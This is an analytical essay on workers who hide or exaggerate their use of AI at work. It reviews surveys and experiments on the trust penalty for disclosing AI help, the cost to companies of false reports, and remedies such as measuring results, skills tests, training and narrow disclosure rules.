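Some workers hide their AI use rather than exaggerate it. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, between 15% and 63% of respondents said they had hidden AI's part in their work from a manager or passed off its output as their own. As with exaggeration, the figure depends heavily on who answered and what the survey counted.

### How many workers conceal it?

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of it. Employees who use AI at work said how often they had avoided revealing that they use it and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. The report's main result is that 57% had used AI in "non-transparent ways". That includes everyone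 who gave any answer except "never", however rarely they had done it. About four in ten had done each of the two things at least sometimes.

It isn't entirely clear what the 57% measures. According to the University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, these employees hide their AI use and present AI's work as their own, but the report uses "or" instead of "and". The report's chart fits neither version. It gives 55% for one act and 61% for the other, so at most 55% did both and at least 61% did one or more. The 57% is probably a rough average of the two figures.

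*3 in 5 workers are secretly using AI* (ResumeBuilder, 2026) reports a higher figure for a much narrower group. ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing site, surveyed 1,000 full-time US workers in April 2026, all of whom were already worried about layoffs at their company. Of these, 607 had used AI to take on tasks that a coworker used to do, and 62.8% of the 607 hadn't told their manager how much of the work AI was doing. That is about 38% of the full sample. However, 38.7% of the 607 had mentioned AI without saying how much it did. If those people are all among the 62.8%, as the wording implies, only about 24% of the 607 hadn't mentioned AI at all.

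In ResumeBuilder's data, 74.3% of workers at companies that had already laid people off had taken over a coworker's tasks with AI, whether or not they told anyone. Caldwell (2026) misreports this figure in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, a feature published by the HR-software firm Deel. She writes that concealment rose to 74.3% at these companies, which makes the result look worse.

Two other surveys with nearly the same question got very different results. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports that 45% of US workers surveyed by OutreachX, a marketing agency, had used AI without telling a manager. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* reports that only 15% had used it privately without telling their manager, while 25% had used it openly with their team. Part of the gap may come from how many people used AI at all. In the second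 survey, AI played some role in the working week of just 52% of respondents, so the share of those users who didn't tell their manager could be as high as 29%.

Not telling a manager about AI use is also weak evidence of hiding it. On their podcast, Holtz and Hobson (*The New Phase of AI Adoption is All About Behaviors*, 2026) discuss a survey for Arden University, which found that 53% of 2,000 working adults don't tell their supervisors how they use AI. Someone whose boss knows she uses it but has never asked for details could truthfully give that answer.

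The survey behind Euronews' September report is better on this point because it asked about specific acts. Of its nearly 10,000 respondents in Europe and the Americas, 39% had handed in AI-assisted work without saying so, 30% had accepted praise for it, and 64% had used AI to complete work they couldn't have done alone. If a manager doesn't know about the help, she will credit the employee with a skill he doesn't have. Hiding AI use can therefore mislead an employer about a worker's ability as badly as boasting about it can.

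The headline and summary of Cawley's November story about younger workers don't say how many hide their AI use, but other surveys suggest that young workers are uneasy about AI and use it anyway. *Why half of Gen Z feels guilty using AI at work* (Stan, 2026) takes the finding in its title from a global survey. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) covers a Seramount survey of more than 1,800 US white-collar workers, in which 58% of Generation Z used AI in their current jobs, about the same as the 60% of baby boomers. GCheck and WalkMe found that this age group also exaggerates its AI use most. The same young people may both hide and exaggerate their use, or the group may just include many who hide it and many others who exaggerate it.

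### What are they afraid of?

BetaNews reports that the workers in the OutreachX survey who hid their AI use mostly feared looking lazy, less competent or like cheats, and some were unsure of the rules. Another 30% hid it because they thought it could cost them their job. In ResumeBuilder's survey, 61.6% of respondents who had taken over a coworker's tasks said they would worry about their own job if their manager fully understood how much of their work AI was doing. To explain the extra output, half said they were taking the initiative to grow into the role, and 28.2% said they were just working harder.

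Even people without a boss can have reason to hide their AI use from customers. Caldwell interviewed Grant Wycliff, the president of an audio company, who used Claude to finish a technology assessment in hours instead of a full day. He wasn't sure how a client who was paying for experts would react, so he told the client that "improved tools" had made his research and writing more efficient. He calls this true but "intentionally vague".

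Some workers have reason to hide their AI use because they have broken a rule, or think they may have. Among employees whose organisation bans generative AI, 67% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had done things such as uploading company information to a public AI tool, compared with 33% of those in organisations with no policy. Under a ban, admitting to AI use means admitting to misconduct, even if the work is good. A colleague of one of Caldwell's interviewees preferred a personal AI subscription over the company's approved tool because it gave better results. Someone in that position might be happy to say they use AI but unwilling to say which tool.

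Mistrust of their employer can also lead workers to hide their AI use, according to a study by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers described in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* If a company has just cut staff, workers asked how AI helps them may suspect that it is looking for more jobs to cut.

### Do colleagues think less of AI users?

Workers expect others to think less of them if they disclose their AI use. In an experiment by researchers at Duke University, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard for a task at work. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to disclose it. When the researchers asked 1,215 other people to rate descriptions of employees, they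 rated those who had help from AI as lazier. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and people who disclosed AI use lost trust in all of them.

Atlassian, which sells software for teams, tested this on 961 full-time US knowledge workers between 30 March and 7 April 2026. They all read the same e-mail, a summary of a business proposal, from the same imaginary colleague, along with a short note on how the colleague had done the work. The note either didn't mention AI or disclosed its use, with varying amounts of detail and different reasons for using it. Because everyone read the same e-mail, its quality can't explain any difference in the ratings.

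Participants who knew the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend her to a senior leader for a high-visibility project. Her stated reason for using AI made some difference. When she said AI "saved me time", 43% would recommend her and 45% gave her credit for effort. When she said it supported the team and the client, those figures rose to 51% and 56%. If those two versions are typical, about 70% would have recommended the colleague who said nothing about AI.

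Atlassian says participants rated the AI user as "10x lazier", but it doesn't explain what the figure compares. It can't be comparing average scores on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, because the highest score is only five or seven times the lowest. More likely, it compares the share of people in each group who called the colleague lazy. That could mean a rise from 2% to 20%, with four out of five people still not calling her lazy, or a rise from 5% to 50%. The 24-point figure is much safer to use.

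The experiment has other limits. The participants knew the colleague only from one e-mail and one note, while real coworkers have usually seen years of a colleague's work and may care less about how she wrote a single message. The decision also had no consequences for the participants.

Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose teams celebrate AI use, and that these participants rated the AI user as more efficient. But Atlassian couldn't assign people to teams at random. People who like AI may be more likely to join a team that celebrates it, and they would probably have judged the AI user kindly anyway.

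### Do managers trust them less?

Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker put managers' money at stake in six studies for *The Leadership Quarterly*. Five were economic games, and the sixth was a field study of academics who supervise graduate students, according to בליזובסקי (2026), in *שימוש בבינה מלאכותית בעבודה פוגע באמון של המנהלים בעובדים*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

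Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, describes the main game. The researchers paid people to write a social-media post by any method they liked and report how many minutes it took. Detection software then classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised. In the first study, 392 full-time managers, who had supervised people for an average of 10.5 years, learned the classification but never saw the post. Each decided whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to check it.

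The manager earned $1.50 by relying on an honest report, nothing by relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 by checking. The worker earned $0.75 if the manager relied on an honest report and up to $1.50 if the manager relied on an exaggerated one.

In the study's best-known result, the estimated chance that a manager would rely on the time report was 68% when the worker had written the post and 24% when AI had. For a plagiarised post it was 11%. These figures aren't ratings of the work or the share of employees whom managers trusted in general. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the workers were.

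Because of the payoffs, a small difference in managers' beliefs could have produced a large gap in their decisions. Checking a report earns a manager $1.00 for certain, while relying on it earns $1.50 if it is honest and nothing otherwise. Relying therefore pays better on average only if she thinks the report has more than a two-thirds chance of being honest. Suppose she thinks that 70% of people who write their own posts report their time honestly, but only 60% of people who use AI do. She would earn more on average by relying on every report from the first group and checking every report from the second. The fall from 68% to 24% shows that many managers changed their decision, but it doesn't measure how much less honest they thought AI users were.

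Some of the suspicion may also have been reasonable. A person who gets a post from a chatbot in one minute can exaggerate more by claiming ten than a person who spent eight minutes writing. If AI users did inflate their minutes more often, it was sensible for managers to doubt their time reports, but that doesn't necessarily justify doubting whether they keep deadlines or tell the truth about a budget. The suspicion matters for claims like Maria's, because managers may be slow to believe what AI users say about how long things take.

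The game also differs from ordinary disclosure because the managers learned about the AI from detection software, not from the worker. The study therefore measures what happens when a manager finds out. Atlassian's experiment is closer to the choice a worker faces when deciding whether to mention AI.

Only where the employer explicitly encouraged AI use did the penalty shrink so much that it was no longer statistically significant. It persisted where the employer banned AI or had no policy, according to Holtz and Hobson, and even where the employer allowed AI, according to בליזובסקי. Dolan reports that neither the managers' own use of AI nor the importance of the task had this effect.

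Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that AI users lose trust even at workplaces that encourage AI. The other three accounts contradict this, and they are more likely to be right because they describe the policy result in detail and agree with one another. But there can still be a small penalty when a result isn't statistically significant, so encouragement may have reduced the distrust without removing it.

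### Can the same person boast and hide?

These experiments test what happens when people connect AI with a particular piece of work. Workers who exaggerate are often describing their AI use in general, as in "I use AI all the time" or "I'm good with it". A worker could benefit from a reputation as an AI user and still suffer when her boss learns that AI wrote one of her memos. That would explain how exaggerating and hiding AI use can both be common, and even how one person can do both.

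Maria, for example, could exaggerate her AI use and hide it in the same week. In a meeting on Tuesday, her manager asks who has been using the AI assistant. Maria has opened it twice this month, but she says she uses it for almost everything, and her manager looks pleased. On Thursday the finance director asks her for a page on why freight costs have gone up. The assistant drafts it in five minutes, Maria corrects two figures, and the director replies that it is the clearest explanation she has had all year. Maria thanks her without mentioning the assistant.

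She wants to look good to both people, but her manager is counting how many workers use AI, while the director is judging how well she understands freight costs. A usage log would reveal both the exaggeration and the concealment, because it would show that she rarely opens the assistant and that she opened it on Thursday.

Several experiments have measured what workers lose by disclosing AI use on a particular task, but the gain from a general reputation for using AI is harder to measure. Some employers have rewarded AI use in appraisals, and the survey that Stan covers found that AI skills are starting to outrank experience and a degree in hiring. Neither shows what Maria gains by telling her manager on Tuesday that she uses AI for everything. Atlassian's results suggest she should at least keep the boast general, since the colleague got less credit for the explanation "saved me time" than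 for a reason about the team.

The policy result is a problem for this explanation. Workers have the most reason to boast at employers that push AI hardest, but admitting to AI help should also be least risky there. Maria would have little reason to keep quiet on Thursday at such a company, while at one that bans AI she would have good reason to keep quiet and none to boast. The simpler explanation is that the workers who boast about using AI and the workers who hide it are different people, with different workplaces or bosses.

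I think both are partly true, because a company's policy doesn't bind everyone whose opinion matters to a worker. The finance director may privately think that AI is for people who can't write, whatever head office has announced. Wycliff's client had no reason to care about his company's attitude to AI. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues also found both pressure to use AI and hidden use in the same broad population. It found that 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work, but it doesn't show how many of them were also hiding their use.

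### What if most people are open about it?

Hiding AI use seems less common in Atlassian's double-blind survey of 1,006 office workers, conducted between 24 April and 6 May 2026. About three in four said they were open about their AI use with their manager and peers. Elsewhere, Atlassian puts the share who are "entirely transparent" with them at nearly 80%. If those who said they were open always disclose their AI use, at most about a quarter of respondents can be hiding it from anyone at work.

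But a worker can be open about using AI and still not mention it on a particular memo. If her colleagues know that she uses the assistant, she may see no need to label each document. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people had ever done something, while Atlassian asked how they usually behave. If 75% of a workforce were generally open and 61% had at some time done the more common of the two acts in the Melbourne survey, at least 36% would be in both groups (75 + 61 − 100). This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the two surveys covered different people.

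The three-in-four figure could also be too high, since "I'm open about it" is a flattering answer. On the other hand, if disclosure hurt workers as much in daily life as it did in Atlassian's experiment, it would be odd for so many to keep doing it. Perhaps those who are open mostly work for managers who like AI, or familiar colleagues are more forgiving than strangers reading a single e-mail.

The easiest way to learn more would be to ask the same people about both exaggerating and hiding, as the OutreachX survey did. According to BetaNews, 25% of workers admitted exaggerating their AI skills, and 45% had used AI without telling a manager. If the two were unrelated, about 11% of workers would have done both (0.25 × 0.45). An overlap near zero would support the view that different people do each. An overlap well above 11% would suggest that the same people tend to do both, though respondents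 who say yes to everything would also raise it. WalkMe's 2025 survey asked more directly whether people exaggerated their AI use to some and played it down to others, but the published shares don't show how many did both.

A stronger test would compare what workers tell their managers with usage logs. Suppose a company's managers ask 500 employees how much they used AI last month and, a few weeks later, how they produced a particular report. If Maria's week is typical, many of the people who overstate their monthly use will leave AI out of their account of the report. If the people who exaggerate are not the ones who hide their use, those who overstate their monthly use will mostly be truthful about the report, or will exaggerate AI's part in it too. The company should ask half the employees the questions in the opposite order, in case answering one affects the other.

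Researchers could also test whether workers gain from seeming keen on AI. They could show managers two employee profiles, without any work samples, that differ only in that one describes a keen AI user. If managers preferred the keen user but marked down the same person's AI-assisted memo, workers would have a reason to boast about using AI in general and hide it in specific work. If managers didn't prefer the keen user even at companies that encourage AI, Maria would have gained nothing from her boast on Tuesday.

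## What do false reports cost a company, and what can it do?

Companies rely partly on what workers tell them when they decide how many AI licences to buy, whom to train and how many people to employ. Suppose a company has 100 workers and AI saves each of them two hours a week. If 70 truthfully report two hours and 30 claim five, the average report is 2.9 hours, which is 45% more than the real saving.

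A mistake of that size can be expensive. The company's 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, and AI has cut the total work from 4,000 hours a week to 3,800, which 95 people could do. But the company believes the work takes only 3,710 hours, so it cuts seven jobs. The remaining 93 people can work 3,720 hours, which leaves the company 80 hours short every week.

Now suppose the company has cut no jobs, and another 30 workers who save two hours report saving none. The average reported saving falls to 2.3 hours because the two kinds of false report partly cancel out.

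| What workers report | Average | Company total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tells the truth | 2.0 hours | 200 hours | None |
| 30 add three hours | 2.9 hours | 290 hours | 45% too high |
| 30 add three hours and 30 others hide two | 2.3 hours | 230 hours | 15% too high |

The total is now closer to the truth, but the company no longer knows who gains from AI. Sixty of its 100 reports are wrong, by 2.5 hours on average. If it takes licences away from the 30 workers who report no saving, it loses 60 hours of saved time a week. If it asks the 30 who report five hours to teach their colleagues, the teachers will be no better with AI than anyone else.

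False reports also distort comparisons over time. If the number of exaggerators rises from 30 to 40 and nobody hides anything, the reported average rises 10%, from 2.9 to 3.2 hours, without any real progress. If workers become more honest, reported savings can fall even as real savings grow.

One easy safeguard is to look at the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted by size. It is two hours in every row of the table. In a real company, savings differ from worker to worker, so false reports would move the median too, though usually less than they would move the average. The company also can't tell from the median whose reports to believe.

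### Do executives and workers see AI differently?

In a survey by Asana, which sells software for managing work, executives rated their companies' use of AI more highly than workers did. Asana asked 300 executives and 700 office workers in July and August 2026 how well their organisations use AI and turn it into results. The executives gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100 and the workers 58.2, according to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026). Of the executives, 61% said leaders have full visibility into daily AI use, compared with 36% of the workers. Yet 72% of the executives said employees use AI tools that the company hasn't approved, so at least 33% of them must have said both (61 + 72 − 100 = 33).

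The difference in scores was 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones. Inflated reports could produce this pattern, because large companies have more layers of management. If three layers of managers each round a figure up by 10%, a two-hour saving becomes 2.7 hours by the time it reaches the top. But executives in large companies are also further from the work, and many of them chose the tools they were rating. They may also be generalising from their own experience. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 60% of leaders who use AI regularly said it saves them at least a day a week, compared with 42% of staff without managerial duties.

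There are two more reasons to treat Asana's result with caution. First, in June the company launched a product that it says will close the "AI productivity gap" (Law, 2026, *Only 5% of Companies Are Closing the AI Productivity Gap*). Second, its respondents came from a commercial survey panel, and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Firm Data on AI* that paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, up to 80% in one earlier estimate.

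Surveys also show a mismatch between reported gains in productivity or speed and reported returns to the company. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of the respondents who use AI at work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. Atlassian found a similar gap among executives, 89% of whom said AI increases speed, while 6% were sure they had clear examples of a company-wide return.

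An even more discouraging figure circulated in August 2026 with Mark Ma's Fortune article *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The figure comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these executives, 89% reported that AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. The sample is much better than Asana's, because central banks helped to recruit most of the executives. But the survey is a harsh test of AI, because generative AI was barely in use when the three years began.

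None of these results shows that exaggeration by workers is the cause. About 72% of the AI users who rated their own productivity for McKinsey were executives or senior managers, so most of the 80% can't be staff trying to impress them. The effect of exaggeration is also too small to explain the results. In the invented company, correcting the false reports would lower the expected gain from 2.9 hours a week (about 7% of working time) to two hours (5%), but many executives report no gain at all.

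Much of the saved time may never turn into sales. In BCG's survey, 66% of non-managerial staff who use AI regularly said they get little or no guidance on what to do with the time it saves, and more than half don't spend it on more strategic work.

Finance chiefs gave inconsistent answers about AI's effect even on their own companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), nearly 750 of them estimated on average that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effect on revenue and staff numbers imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue arrives late, and the 1.8% estimate does roughly match the gain that the revenue and staffing forecasts imply for 2026. Some finance chiefs may also have heard inflated accounts from their staff, but the survey can't separate that from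 a delay in revenue.

### Judging results without looking at AI use

No published experiment seems to have tested whether any remedy makes workers' reports about AI more truthful. There are experiments or tests on closely related questions for some remedies, but only surveys and advice for others. In the surveys, successful companies may differ from the rest in many ways.

The best experimental evidence favours judging workers by their results and hiding their AI use from evaluators. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers through the job platform Upwork to categorise images. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist rated them afterwards, and 30% would get the chance to repeat the job for double pay.

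For a randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker had been. For a second group, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers in both groups knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted job again. Even so, workers whose AI use was visible switched less often (in 26.2% of cases, versus 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4%, versus 79.1%).

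To reassure a third group, Almog told them the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records, but they also held back from using AI. Their caution had some basis, because returning workers who rated one another penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The raters' own pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

These freelancers feared looking too dependent on AI. Workers at a company with a token leaderboard have reason to fear that they seem to use it too little, so making their use visible could increase it. Both groups would be adjusting their AI use to please whoever is watching, which could make their work worse. The experiment used one short task and a simple form of AI, so the effect in an office may be larger or smaller.

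BCG (2026) gives companies much the same advice, which is to "measure value, not adoption". The survey evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks. McKinsey's "high performers" are twice as likely as other respondents to say that their organisations have set processes for measuring AI's impact. But McKinsey counts respondents as high performers only if they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI, and a company that doesn't measure AI's impact would struggle to estimate that share.

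Measuring results is also harder than counting logins. A two-hour saving is 5% of a 40-hour week. If a team's weekly output normally varies by about 20% for other reasons, a company would need roughly 250 team-weeks with AI and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten teams could supply that in a year. Effects on single tasks can be easier to detect. Daniel's delivery plan takes 25% longer with AI, so about ten weeks of each method, in random order, would probably be enough even if his times also varied by about 20%.

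Like token counts, targets for results are subject to Goodhart's law and have side effects. A company that rewards Daniel for planning faster would also have to count late deliveries and the time the dispatcher spends fixing his plans.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of programmers, suggests holding workshops or hackathons built around real work, both to train staff and to find out where AI helps. These also let the company see people use the tools, so it doesn't have to depend on a questionnaire.

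### Testing skills

People's ratings of their own AI skill are a very poor guide to how they do on a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that measured both and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The uncertainty range runs from slightly below zero to 0.156, which is still low. All three studies come from one research programme, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its figures.

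A separate study, *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness. It gave 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan 25 multiple-choice questions set in realistic classroom situations and asked them to rate themselves. Some overestimated their skill and others underestimated it. The teachers were answering researchers, with no manager to impress, so honest misjudgement is probably the main reason for the mismatch. A company would therefore learn little by asking workers how good they are, even if it persuaded them all to be sincere.

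Verí describes a 20-question test on generative AI that predicted students' performance on AI-supported tasks better than their own ratings of their ChatGPT skill did. But Verí found no validated pass marks for workplaces, and no test that covers all the skills needed to supervise AI agents, such as limiting what an agent may change and knowing when to stop it.

Short tests are also too imprecise for decisions about individuals. The norms for one 12-question test come from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. The test's published reliability implies that a person's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so someone who scores 8 could belong near the bottom or near the top. A company could use such a test to compare departments and decide where to offer training. If it used the scores for promotions, people would have a reason to cheat, and a chatbot could answer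 many of the questions for them.

Testing would expose overstated skill but not overstated savings. Maria could get full marks and still claim that her 35-minute summary takes ten.

### Training

Workers who know how to use AI tools have less need to exaggerate their use. Only 36% of BCG's respondents felt properly trained, the same share as in 2025, and about half of the exaggerators in GCheck's survey gave a lack of training as a reason.

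*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a workshop improved how students managed their use of AI during a science task. Their self-ratings hardly changed and predicted neither how they handled the AI nor how well they did. A company that asks staff after a course whether they feel more skilled could therefore miss a real improvement. The study didn't involve employees or examine whether training makes people more truthful.

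In Asana's survey, 59% of workers in the most successful group of organisations reported comprehensive AI training, compared with 29% in a less advanced group. Training may have contributed to the success, or successful organisations may have had more money for courses.

A two-hour training workshop for 100 people takes up 200 hours of working time. If it raises each person's real saving by 15 minutes a week, the company gets those hours back in eight weeks. If it doesn't, the company has lost the equivalent of a week's existing savings.

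### Anonymous feedback and disclosure rules

Anonymous feedback removes the personal reward for exaggerating and much of the risk in admitting that AI helps. In the invented company, it could bring the average back to two hours. It couldn't show who gains from AI, because the answers carry no names, but the company could instead ask which tasks AI speeds up, which it slows down and which ones workers have given up trying to use it for. Workers who honestly misjudge their savings would still give wrong answers, so the company could then time a few of those tasks.

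In a small company, workers may doubt that a survey is anonymous, especially if it asks for their department and age. The coin-toss method would protect them, but it is too imprecise for 100 people. If 30 of them had exaggerated, its estimate could easily fall anywhere between 14% and 46%.

Disclosure rules are riskier. Requiring workers to label everything they make with AI would expose some hidden use, but it would also make that use visible to everyone who judges them. When their AI use was visible in this way, Almog's freelancers used AI less and made more mistakes. Workers who disclose AI use also lose trust, unless their employer clearly encourages it. A blanket rule could lead honest workers to avoid useful tools and others to leave off the label.

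A narrower rule would probably do less damage. The company could list the approved tools and the data that staff may put into them, and make staff disclose AI use only when a client, a reviewer or the law requires it. For her page on freight costs, Maria might have to state who checked the figures and against what, so that the finance director could judge the page's reliability. She would have to do the same if she had written every word herself. No study seems to have compared narrow rules with blanket ones.

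### Managers who support AI without scoring it

BCG's survey suggests that employees benefit more from a clear AI strategy than from better access to tools. Among regular users who had neither a clear strategy nor strong access, 55% said AI had improved important business results. The share was 60% among those with strong access alone, 80% among those with a clear strategy alone, and 83% among those with both. BCG therefore claims that strategy adds 25 percentage points and better tools only five.

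The comparison is weak evidence of what a strategy causes. The same employees judged both the strategy and the results, so people who think well of their leaders may have rated both highly. BCG also sells advice on strategy. The comparison would count exaggerated benefits from AI as improvements, which is a particular problem at companies whose leaders have made AI a priority.

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper for the Munich research network CESifo, uses better data. It follows more than 30,000 US employees in a panel run by Gallup, where Makridis works. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to report using AI several times a week than similar employees who didn't. People who got useful feedback and trusted their leaders were more likely to call the strategy clear, which suggests that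 employees judged clarity more by everyday management than by formal announcements.

Employees who used AI frequently without a clear company strategy had more burnout. When Makridis compared the same people before and after they changed employers, a clear strategy offset most of that difference. He didn't assign strategies to companies at random, so other differences between the workplaces could be responsible. The AI use is also self-reported, and employees may learn from a clear strategy which answer sounds good.

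Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, professors at Harvard Business School, distinguish compliance from adoption. They say people who feel that AI threatens their professional identity may agree to use it and then avoid it, which they call "symbolic adoption". *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026) gives Narayandas's example of salespeople who refused to enter their data in early sales software because it might expose how they really won deals. Narayandas thinks mandates backfire most when executives announce AI plans and job cuts together.

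Narayandas and Zhang write that AI may threaten people by taking over the work that made them valuable, moving decisions from them to the software, or shrinking their influence over a team or budget. Daniel faces the first two threats if the assistant plans the deliveries and he only approves them. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, the professors recommend making several changes together: redefining the job around harder judgements, giving people the right to overrule AI, presenting it as an aid, offering a credible path to other work and having a senior executive back the change. Daniel, for example, could handle the exceptions that the assistant gets wrong and make the final decision on every route.

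This advice is untested. The professors developed it for managers who must approve technology that could weaken their own position, and Dunham's article extends it to employees in general. It also addresses only part of the problem, because an appraisal like Daniel's rewards faking even if nobody feels threatened.

Some survey results support scoring employees on their AI use. McKinsey's high performers are more likely than others to consider employees' AI use in performance management, and BCG lists rewarding and recognising AI adoption among the five measures most closely associated with job satisfaction and business results. In both surveys, though, respondents reported the success themselves. Public thanks for a useful idea may also do less harm than a usage score that affects pay, but neither survey compared the two.

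A manager can support AI without a score by asking staff which task the assistant made worse this week and thanking them for their answers. Maria can then mention the 55-minute invoice summary without looking behind the times. McEachran reports similar advice from experts, who recommend combining training with a workplace where staff can admit uncertainty. A few people will use this freedom to avoid learning a tool that would help them, so the manager still has to follow up on tasks where others have shown a real gain.

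Workers are unlikely to answer such questions honestly if they think they will lose their jobs because of their answers. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive, though productive companies may just have happier staff. Ma concludes in Fortune that layoffs in the name of AI undermine the gains companies hope to get from it. A company could promise not to cut jobs because of time that workers report saving, but it would have to keep that promise even when the savings turned out to be real.
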